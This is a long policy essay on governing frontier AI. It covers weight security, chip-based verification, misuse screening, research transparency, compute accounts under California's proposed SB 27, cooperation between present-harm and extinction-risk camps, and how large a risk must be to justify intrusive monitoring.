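Developers of closed models need to protect their weights from theft. Running a stolen model takes far less compute than training one, so a regulator who looked only for large training runs would probably miss the thief. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside protected hardware, which makes it much harder for an intruder in a cloud provider's network to copy them.

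The same hardware can help inspectors. AI chips can already report securely, to some extent, on the code they are running, and Fist and colleagues want government and industry to develop this ability further. Two countries could then verify limits on AI without large-scale inspections. But Fist and colleagues write that barely 50 people worldwide are working on AI verification, and that none of the technology is mature. They fear that without working verification technology, "pacing" AI, or deliberately slowing its development, would in practice mean stopping it.

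Monitoring can therefore make model weights more or less secure, depending on what the inspector receives. A signed statement that a chip is running approved code wouldn't help a thief steal the weights, but every inspector who holds a decryption key or has access to a hidden entrance to the data centre is another person whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or hack. Plan A's requirement that licensed data centres be well defended would reduce this danger but not remove it.

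### Screening conversations for misuse

AI companies already search users' conversations for signs of violence. In February 2026, a ChatGPT user killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the user's account months earlier. According to an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, the company's leaders did not alert the police because they decided that the user's posts did not amount to a credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm. After the attack, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI executives to discuss when they should alert the police.

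In this case screening found the right person, and the company then had to decide what to do. More data would not necessarily have led it to a better decision. A lower threshold for calling the police might have, but it would also have hurt people who never meant any harm. Suppose a service with 500 million users reported one in 100,000 of them each year. The police would receive 5,000 names, and if five of those people were planning a killing, the other 4,995 would come under investigation for something they had typed.

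Sensors that classify workloads would add nothing here, because a power meter or network monitor can't distinguish a violent message from any other short request. Officials who could read the contents might replace the company's screening with their own, but they would face the same large number of false alarms, and they would see users' messages without having to go through the company.

Company screening weakens the case for giving the state access to users' conversations, because companies are already looking for the most alarming ones. But screening makes conversations somewhat less confidential, and it conflicts with zero data retention and with services whose operators cannot read what users send. Companies also cannot screen the use of open-weight models on private machines. A society that wants both private AI and protection from misuse will have to rely more on defences outside the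 model, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

### Research transparency

Companies could open their research to outsiders while keeping customers' conversations private. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes how little outsiders learn now. Its author works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and helped prepare a report on the risk that developers might lose control of their systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part in the report.

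METR had to show in advance why each question mattered to that risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove whatever they chose. For months, only a few METR employees could discuss the material. A friend of the author's compared the exercise to checking a building's security by asking the owners about unlocked doors, without seeing the plans.

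Under Plan A's version of total research transparency, outsiders could read the training code and repeat the experiments, but model weights would stay protected. Researchers at rival companies, who have the expertise and a motive to find faults, could check whether a developer was breaking a rule. Inspectors at declared sites would then have much less to do. However, transparency would not expose an undeclared laboratory, so a government worried about secret projects would still want to know where the chips were.

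The METR author expects the world to settle for a narrower arrangement based on outside auditors, because the companies and the United States would lose so much from full disclosure. Fist and colleagues propose a more modest version, in which companies would be encouraged to publish general findings about AI progress and to report how far they have automated their own research. The law would require disclosure only about risk management, including incidents and the documents that describe how a model should behave. They argue that leading American and Chinese companies already know most of the general science, and that OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3's design and training in 2020.

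### Compute accounts as a middle course

A developer can also reveal how it divides its compute without revealing its research. This matters most to people who fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They want to limit the compute used for that research while letting companies keep serving customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could account for its chips.

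The company would first log every workload, including the type of chip and the hours it ran. For research, the log would also record the person responsible, the code and the datasets. For inference, it would record the customer's account key or login, the model, the amount of text processed, and a transcript of the conversation unless the customer had zero data retention.

AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the workloads by whether they advance AI capabilities. Work that improved both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work. The company would convert its different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimate how much capacity had stood idle.

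The public would see only the totals. In the first of two invented examples, a company that faces no limit spends 66 per cent of its compute on capabilities research. In the second, the company has to slow down, and it spends 20 per cent on capabilities research and 51 per cent on serving customers. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing such figures every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would check the results.

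They do not think these basic accounts would withstand a company determined to mislead, but they argue that additional auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported using 20 per cent of its compute on capabilities could really be using 26 per cent, nearly a third more than it reported. If it means 6 per cent of the reported figure, the true share could be as high as about 21 per cent.

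Such accounts intrude on the public much less than a tap on a cable does. The published figures identify no customer, and no official needs to hold the underlying data. But the company's private database would link customers' accounts to transcripts, so privacy depends on which records the auditor may open and how long the company keeps them. The accounts also require a judgement about what counts as capabilities research, which Dean and Larsen admit is hard to define precisely. A company could argue in court that the law was compelling it to publish an opinion. Lu's analysis suggests that a plain count of chip-hours would be easier to defend.

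A California bill, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would require accounts of this kind. State Senator Josh Becker announced it in a video on his official website, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. He and Bonta presented it at a press conference on 7 December 2026 (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). The legislature begins its main work on 4 January, so the bill is still a proposal and legislators may change it.

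Under SB 27, the largest developers would publish every month how they divide their compute among research and development, reducing risks, and serving customers. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill covers a company if it has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Becker told reporters that it would apply to five companies, which he did not name. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

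From April 2027, the bill would also cap the share of their compute that these companies could use for frontier research. After finishing or changing a new model, they would have to wait before using it to automate that research, though they could sell access to it immediately. The bill does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait. The Office of Emergency Services could adjust the limits, but Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* says the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options.

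Independent verification of the monthly reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Lifland and colleagues note that the regulator would have no power of its own to audit the reports until then. This is a serious gap, given Dean and Larsen's doubts about basic accounts. Lifland and colleagues also fear that the limits will come too late. They think the bill might gain about a year on an optimistic view, but some of them expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027.

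The cap is more controversial than the reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill but says he would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He also reports that an OpenAI employee known as Roon supports other parts of the bill but worries about limits expressed as a fraction of compute. One drawback of such limits is that a company that doubled its chips could double its research and remain within the cap.

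Congress might override state laws on the development of AI models. Newsweek reports that a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would do so for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it.

In the table, intrusive monitoring means classifying workloads, reading their contents or halting chips from outside.

| Measure | Relation to intrusive monitoring |
|---|---|
| Resilience | Monitoring can buy time for it; good defences reduce the need for monitoring |
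| Public duties on developers | Monitoring supports them by checking for omissions |
| Open-weight models | Monitoring damages them if it serves to enforce a ban on new releases |
| Confidential computing and protection of weights | Signed proofs support them; backdoors damage them |
| Screening of conversations | Chip sensors add nothing; official access to contents would replace company screening |
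| Research transparency | Replaces much inspection of declared sites, but cannot find secret ones |
| Compute accounts | Replace some official inspection if auditors can verify them |

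## Whether people worried about present harms and about extinction can help each other

Fear of extinction has not yet drawn enough supporters for laws on AI. More could come from critics of what AI companies do today, who want action against discriminatory hiring and credit systems, the use of AI for surveillance, and the power of the few companies that own the largest models. But these critics and people worried about extinction have often distrusted each other. People worried about extinction want compute monitoring as a protection, while to the critics it looks much like the surveillance they are fighting.

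### Two loose groups

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some researchers who also wanted to restrain AI companies criticised the letter, saying that it focused on speculative dangers and overlooked harm the industry was already doing.

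In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe what each side believes, but warn that the division into two camps is a caricature. People worried about present harms trace them to prejudice and inequality, which AI reflects and amplifies. They hold developers responsible for what they build, and think it very unlikely that AI will escape all human control in the foreseeable future. People worried about extinction expect that, if development continues, someone will eventually build autonomous systems that nobody can control. They also believe that nobody yet knows how to make such systems' goals compatible with human ones.

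Critics of the extinction camp call it a narrow elite that puts probabilities on catastrophes without evidence and would notice a harm only once it reached everyone. People in that camp reply that they have received more insults than arguments, and that correcting biased algorithms will matter little if AI kills everyone. Yet plenty of people hold both concerns. Both sides distrust companies' assurances and want binding rules, and Bristow and colleagues point out that the two sides support many of the same proposals.

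### The exchange under Grace's essay

Three months before the open letter, the researcher Katja Grace asked why people who feared an AI catastrophe so rarely tried to slow AI down. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists ways to do so, from persuading scientists to change fields to reducing the supply of compute through rules on production and trade. Her first guess about whether people should try was a strong "probably". She also argued that coordination does not require a world government, because people often avoid a technology for their own separate reasons.

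In the comments, Remmelt Ellen suggested that some of those people might be found in movements for privacy, digital democracy and ethical AI. He wrote that these movements already opposed the direction of the industry and did not need an argument about extinction to conclude that building ever larger models was harmful. He thought working with them might not be much harder than funding technical safety research, which he distrusted.

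Carl Shulman, who studies AI risk, doubted that movements focused on present harms would ask for the right things. A campaign against privacy violations would demand privacy rules like the European Union's, but not that a company spend $10 million instead of $10 billion on the chips for a model, because that remedy "wouldn't fit the diagnosis". Campaigners who thought the risk of extinction was nonsense might even oppose measures to prevent it. Shulman expected persuading scientists and officials that the danger was real to achieve much more. He also noted that privacy movements had achieved little in China, which any worldwide limit would have to cover.

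Ellen replied that the movements wanted more than Shulman thought. Privacy campaigners objected to companies training models on people's data without permission. A well-known paper co-written by Timnit Gebru gave several reasons for slowing the growth of language models, including their environmental cost and carelessly chosen training data. Shulman accepted that some leaders disliked large models but doubted that this was a core concern. He thought that if they had to choose, they would pursue a feasible measure against a harm they believed in. He also argued that even a complete victory for data rights might not stop a dangerous system, because developers could train it on text written by other AI systems or on data that users had signed away in terms of service.

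Ellen then asked Koen Holtman, a privacy campaigner since the 1990s, to comment. Holtman mostly supported Shulman's view, writing that privacy campaigners had not stopped companies and governments from collecting everyone's data but had done better at limiting its use. Their demands for fairness and explanation had made it into European and Californian law. Roughly speaking, Holtman wrote, they cared much more about what a model does than about its size. So they were not "natural allies" for a simple ban on models above a certain size, though they would be for an effort to design models that better respected human values. Ellen admitted he had misjudged how far privacy campaigners would go in restricting scale.

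Another commenter thought Shulman had picked an unusually bad pair of examples, because both groups could support rules that made companies explain how their algorithms reach decisions, and could press for regulators with the skill to enforce them. Requiring explanations would make discrimination easier to prove. It would also create demand for research into what goes on inside AI models, which people worried about loss of control badly want.

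Later writing gives some support to both Ellen and Holtman. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the big technology companies, objects to scale itself. It argues that the largest models need so much computing and data that a few companies control them, and it links their size to discrimination, weak privacy and environmental damage. An article in Tech Policy Press supports Holtman's view. It criticises laws that rely on compute thresholds and argues that regulators should ask who is using a system and for what purpose, since a model trained with little compute can still do harm.

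### Whether one fear crowds out the other

People who say that those worried about present harms and those worried about extinction can help each other may mean at least three things. The first is that attention to extinction doesn't reduce attention to present harms. The second is that some policies serve both groups. The third, stronger claim is that every sensible policy serves both, so neither group ever has to give anything up. People often offer evidence for the first two claims as if it supported the third.

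The best evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms comes from experiments. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 people online in three rounds between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third rounds were American, and half of those in the second were British. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophes, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. In the first round, participants rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they answered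 all three questions.

The table shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines compared with no headlines. "Significant" means the result remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Earlier round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28, significant | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant |
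| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42, narrowly not significant | +0.11, not significant |

Headlines about catastrophe made people somewhat more worried about it, but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. In every group in the third round, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

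The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which is the kind of change distraction would produce. It narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). The fall did not reappear in the third round, which was larger and asked each person to rate every harm, whereas the second had asked about one harm picked at random. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third round is compatible with a fall of about 0.2 points on this measure, but not one of 0.4.

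A more serious limit is that survey respondents can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose between them. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make well-documented harms harder to see.

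A post on a forum for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, reported a much smaller survey of 82 people. Those who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about AI bias, though the correlation was weak (0.28). Asking about safety first did not reduce concern about bias, and asking about bias first did not reduce concern about safety. The only significant effect was that people who considered safety first gave more support to policies against bias. This is thin evidence. If half the respondents saw each order of questions, a survey this small would usually miss any difference below about 0.4 standard deviations. With three outcomes tested in both directions, one significant result could easily be luck.

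Institutions' actions after extinction warnings became prominent in 2023 bear more directly on the dispute but are harder to interpret. President Biden's order that October, which made developers report large training runs, also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, after giving it $570,000 over five years in 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. However, three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit the same month concerned catastrophic dangers. Nobody can observe how much money and time present harms would have received without the warnings, but there is little sign that either collapsed.

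*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also finds the argument that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms largely unsupported, because interest in those harms held steady or grew as such talk spread. Narayanan, who with Kapoor argues for resilience over chip controls, once made the argument himself. He has since said that he was wrong, and that the two movements have often benefited from each other despite being generally unwilling to work together.

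Campaigners against present harms may still have a reason for suspicion unrelated to attention. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies use the language of AI safety to resist oversight. One of its examples is Anthropic's 2024 plea to Californian legislators to avoid detailed rules while the science of testing AI was so young. People who fear extinction are awkward allies, however sincere, if companies can use their fears to argue against regulation.

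People worried about extinction may need the help more. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths and struggle to picture exponential growth. Concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships and mental health, so people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Raising concern this way doesn't settle which laws the newly concerned public would support, which was Shulman's point.

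### Policies that serve both groups

Arnold and Toner (2024), two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offer the longest list of shared policies in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*. They argue that the feud mainly helps the industry's lobbyists, who dismiss both kinds of harm. They would begin with better pay and faster hiring, so that regulators have staff who understand AI. They also want more money for research on measuring what AI systems can do, since developers now choose their own tests and can publish the flattering results.

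Independent auditors would then check the companies' claims. Government could create demand for these auditors by requiring a certificate for some of the AI that federal agencies buy, and could supervise them as it supervises the firms that audit public companies. Arnold and Toner also propose a public system for recording AI incidents, with powers to investigate. Developers of high-stakes systems would have to disclose information such as their training data, test results and ways of managing risk. The law should also make clear who pays when AI causes damage.

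None of these measures requires officials to read what people type into a chatbot or to control anyone's chips. The main privacy concern is the disclosure of training data, which can contain personal information, but a description of the data would often be enough. California's SB 53 has since made a small part of the list law, though legislators dropped its audits in the face of the kind of resistance that Arnold and Toner thought a joint campaign might overcome.

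However, the shared policies do not serve both groups equally well. Liability works much better for a discriminatory hiring system, whose victims can sue, than for extinction, which would leave no plaintiffs or courts. Incident records are most useful for harms that happen often. For rare catastrophes, they are useful because smaller failures can give warning. Auditors also have limited time, so checking whether a model treats job applicants fairly leaves less time to check whether it deceives its testers. Coalitions often have such disagreements about priorities.

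In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, someone worried about extinction fought over a present harm and was penalized for it. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic later sought assurances that the US government would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

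In August, a federal court in California had instead found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

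The episode shows that one company took both dangers seriously, but not that two movements can act together. Civil-liberties groups have tended to want rules that do not depend on a supplier's principles. EPIC, for instance, wants a law to stop agencies from getting around limits on data collection by buying the data. That law would bind every agency, whichever company's AI it used, whereas Anthropic's terms could protect people only from misuse of Anthropic's models. The two approaches complement each other reasonably well, because a company that refuses to help with surveillance gives legislators more time to act, and a statute would spare the next company from having to refuse alone.

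### Whether the groups differ only about facts

A commenter on the post that reported the 82-person survey objected that it made harmony between the two groups sound too easy. The commenter said that many people working on extinction risk had wanted only a few companies at the frontier, to reduce the pressure to race, and that anyone worried about corporate power would dislike that. More generally, the commenter wrote that governments that really believed in the danger would give up significant civil liberties, which "wouldn't be acceptable at low x-risk estimates".

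The author replied that any disagreement was about facts, not moral principles, since nobody concerned with bias wants humanity to die out. A person could share the principles of AI ethics and still endorse unpopular measures because they also believe there is a risk of extinction. The author compared the two groups to American supporters of free markets and of immigration, who often oppose each other although their positions fit together in theory. Other laws, such as the European Union's rules for large online platforms, could address concentrated corporate power.

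Even if this reply is entirely right, it does not answer the objection. Suppose two people believe that the state may intrude on privacy only in proportion to the danger it prevents. One puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and the other at one in a million. The same principle may lead the first to accept inspectors in data centres and the second to oppose them. How great a risk must be to justify a given intrusion is a large question in itself. Calling the disagreement factual shows what evidence might end it, but until they have that evidence, the two may be unable to support the same bill.

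The reply is not entirely right either. Bristow and colleagues treat the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as one of the main differences, but they also find a difference in values that does not depend on that likelihood. Research on extinction is mostly based on utilitarian values, under which everyone's interests count, including those of future generations, and the goal is the greatest total benefit. Work on present harms gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Two people could therefore agree that a monitoring scheme would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point and still disagree about the scheme. One would multiply that point by all the lives it might save. The other would ask whose conversations officials would read, and would expect mistakes to harm migrants and political dissidents first. Some people also think that certain searches are wrong whatever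 they prevent.

The survey measured how much people worried and what they supported, but not why, so it cannot show that the claim is true. A positive correlation between the two worries could come from shared principles or from a general dislike of AI.

The author's case is stronger when it rests on a principle both groups accept, that a developer should have to show that its product is reasonably safe. People can accept this rule without agreeing on how likely catastrophe is. A harmless system should pass easily, and regulators have good reason to delay a powerful one if nobody can show that it is safe. The author saw this idea in the EU's AI Act. But the rule places the burden of proof on whoever wants to release a product. A civil libertarian will place it on the state when the state wants to search people's files, for much the same reason, because in both cases the powerful party has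 to justify itself. Two people who agree on that can therefore cooperate for years on rules for companies and still oppose each other when an official asks for the logs.

### Compute monitoring as a test

Compute monitoring shows that not every policy serves both groups, though some kinds of monitoring do. A public report of how much compute each company uses would give critics of corporate power figures that they now have to guess at. A registry of the largest clusters would show how concentrated the industry has become. Both would help an authority look for dangerous projects without exposing chatbot users.

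The interests of people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction conflict once officials can see what customers do. Suppose a legal charity uses an AI system to prepare asylum claims, and an inspector who fears a secret training run wants to copy traffic at the data centre to check that the chips are only answering questions. The charity's clients could be in danger if that traffic reached an immigration office or the government they had fled. Even if the inspector is honest and the fear is well founded, the copy creates the kind of risk that privacy campaigners work to prevent, and this conflict would remain even if the two movements treated each other better.

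Measures against present harms can also make catastrophe harder to prevent. A duty to delete conversations protects the charity's clients, but it also destroys records that an investigator might need to trace someone building a weapon. *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, an essay motivated by concern about extinction, gives a less obvious example. It argues that the best hopes for safe AI begin with training systems to imitate people, so broad limits on the use of human-made data could leave those systems with a poorer grasp of human values. On that view, stronger data rights might make AI more dangerous. The worry is weaker if developers can still license enough data, but it shows why some people who fear extinction would rather argue for regulation openly on the basis of that fear than adopt another movement's cause.

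Ellen and Shulman were arguing about limits on the size of models, which the two groups can agree on more easily than monitoring. Someone who thinks that giant models entrench a few companies and damage the environment could support a cap on the largest data centres without believing that AI might cause extinction. Officials could enforce a high cap mostly by counting buildings, chips and power lines. The coalition could still split over the details. A cap enforced through licences, for example, might protect the companies that already held them, which are the firms that campaigners against corporate power want to weaken.

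A lower cap makes the alliance harder to maintain. To enforce the limit of 16 advanced chips proposed in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, officials would have to look for clusters small enough for a university department or a small company to own, and check what the larger ones were running. People who fear extinction would then be asking privacy campaigners to accept inspections because of a danger that many of those campaigners do not believe in. They would also lack full support from their own side, since thedavidsj and Krueger both fear an AI catastrophe but oppose controls that let a government watch everyone's computing.

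## How large the risk must be to justify a heavy-handed measure

A heavy-handed measure is a compulsory one that restricts or exposes many people's lawful activity to prevent harm by a few. How likely a catastrophe must be to justify such a measure, for example placing inspectors in data centres, depends on what the measure would achieve and what damage it might do. Some measures might therefore be worth adopting against a 1 per cent risk, while others would not be justified even at 40 per cent.

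### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability of catastrophe without the measure, and r the share of that probability that the measure would remove. If the loss from a catastrophe is L, the measure prevents an expected loss of prL, the three numbers multiplied together. Its ordinary cost in liberty, money and delay is C, which people pay whether or not the danger was real. The measure may also make lasting tyranny more likely. If q is the added probability of tyranny and T is the loss from it, the expected cost is qT. The measure is worth adopting if

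prL > C + qT

Dividing both sides by rL gives the break-even probability, p*:

p* = (C + qT) / (rL)

Nobody has measured these quantities for chip controls, so the values here are invented to illustrate the formula. Set the loss from extinction (L) at 1. Suppose lasting tyranny would be four-fifths as bad (T = 0.8) and the measure's ordinary cost is 0.0005 (C). Suppose the measure also removes a fifth of the danger (r = 0.2) but adds a 1 per cent chance of tyranny (q = 0.01). The expected loss from the measure is then 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.0085, and dividing by 0.2 gives a threshold of 4.25 per cent. On these values, someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent should support the measure, and someone who puts it at 1 per cent should oppose it.

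The table shows how the threshold moves when only q and r change.

| Added chance of lasting tyranny | Threshold if the measure removes 20% of the danger | Threshold if it removes 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.25% | 42.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.65% | 6.5% |
| None | 0.25% | 2.5% |

Most public argument about AI risk concerns p, the probability of catastrophe, but the share of that risk a measure would remove and the harm the measure itself would do matter as much. Two people who both put p at 5 per cent would take opposite sides on inspections if one expected them to remove a fifth of the danger and the other a fiftieth. Safeguards against abuse can also strengthen the case for a measure more than a higher estimate of p. In the first example, the risk of tyranny makes up 94 per cent of the measure's expected harm, so cutting that risk tenfold lowers the threshold for p almost sevenfold.

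With p at 10 per cent and r at a fifth, thedavidsj's objection to severe controls would succeed if q exceeded about 2.4 per cent. If Kokotajlo is right that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more, q is negative. A measure that lowered the chance of tyranny by a tenth of a percentage point would be justified in this example even if AI posed no risk of extinction.

### What economists say survival is worth

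*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) makes a similar calculation in dollars. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million when they decide how much to spend on safety. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per head. If the danger would arrive within two decades, spending 5 per cent of national income a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending worked. In most versions of Jones's model, spending at least 1 per cent a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. Jones's March 2025 draft compares this with the Covid pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

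If a life is valued at $10 million, the hypothetical C comes to $5,000 per American and the 1 per cent risk of tyranny to $80,000. Spending on safety research or vaccine factories avoids most of the larger amount because it brings little danger of dictatorship. A risk that easily justifies a large budget may therefore not justify an off switch.

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley similarly argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the lives of present citizens, already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They reject basing government policy on the interests of all future generations, because a government that did so would have to impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for a tiny reduction in risk, which voters could reasonably refuse.

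Counting only people alive today makes delay much more harmful, however. In slides from a talk, Jones (2025) asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for the growth AI might bring. If each doubling of income improved life by the same amount, they should accept up to 33 per cent. If each doubling improved life less as people got richer, they should accept 2 per cent or less, because they would value more years of life above more goods. But AI might also lengthen lives. If it halved death rates, even these more cautious people would accept a 25 per cent risk, because they would consider dying of AI no worse than dying of cancer.

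About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7 per cent of the world's population. If advanced AI would halve that number, and every death counts equally, a ten-year delay would result in deaths equal to about 3.7 per cent of L. Adding this to C in the first example raises the threshold from 4.25 to about 23 per cent. Kokotajlo would object that less powerful AI could deliver much of the medical progress during a slowdown. Someone who counts all future generations would object that a decade's delay is trivial compared with everything humanity might lose. On that view, C is close to zero and the threshold is about 4 per cent. People who agree on the facts about a ten-year slowdown can therefore still differ nearly sixfold on how large the risk must be to justify it.

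### Current estimates of the danger

In the 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). For that paper, an audience at Harvard answered a slightly changed version of the question, and their average before the event began was about 50 per cent. They had chosen to attend a talk on extinction, so their answers are a poor guide to what other people think.

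Newer surveys cover different outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of prediction. Its latest published results on catastrophe, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from May and June 2026. The panel considered an event in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 and let them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. They defined catastrophe much more broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things such as democracy and privacy.

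| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
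| Saeri and colleagues' experts, late 2025 | More than a million deaths, or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | Mean 21.5%, or 12% with "pragmatic" countermeasures |

The highest expert figures do not make the strongest case for control. A million deaths is about one eight-thousandth of humanity. If only deaths count, that loss is about a quarter of the invented C, so the measure would not be worth adopting even if the catastrophe were otherwise certain and the measure were sure to prevent it. If an event killed exactly a tenth of humanity, L would be 0.1 and the first example's threshold would rise from 4.25 to 42.5 per cent. The panel's 10 per cent is far below that, although the panel's definition also covers much worse events, up to extinction.

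Much also depends on which of the panel's scenarios comes true. In the "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the "rapid" scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In an earlier round, experts predicted that 23 per cent of their fellow panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel. That figure is not the probability of rapid progress, so it cannot be used to combine the two forecasts. The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed out the difference.

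The formula requires the probability of catastrophe without the measure. A reader of an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a forecaster who expects governments to respond to danger will already have lowered the estimate. Some of the panel reasoned this way, expecting smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Using their estimates to argue that such laws are unnecessary would be circular.

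If AI progress is rapid, the median expert on the same panel sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. An authoritarian turn need not last, and the forecast does not isolate the effect of chip controls. But it is a little evidence that new powers of control could easily come into the hands of a government that would abuse them. It also gives some support to the view that unrestricted AI itself threatens democracy.

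### Whether guesses can justify coercion

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any of these numbers should influence a law that restricts people's freedom. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they find no basis for such estimates. An insurer can judge a driver's risk from the records of thousands of similar drivers, but nothing in the past resembles superintelligence closely enough to do the same. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid larger than any they have seen hit the Earth because they know how often smaller ones strike and how frequency falls with size. No similar theory covers technology and politics, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the forecasts are guesses.

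We cannot tell from forecasters' past success whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. They calculate that detecting this flaw would take about 100 million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another. Someone could therefore have an excellent record and still exaggerate the risk of extinction ten-thousandfold.

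The forecasts vary enormously. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 experts and forecasters who disagreed about the danger. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. If a measure removed a fifth of the danger, the worried group's figure would exceed every threshold in the first table, while the sceptics' figure would fall below all of them, even if the measure carried no risk of tyranny.

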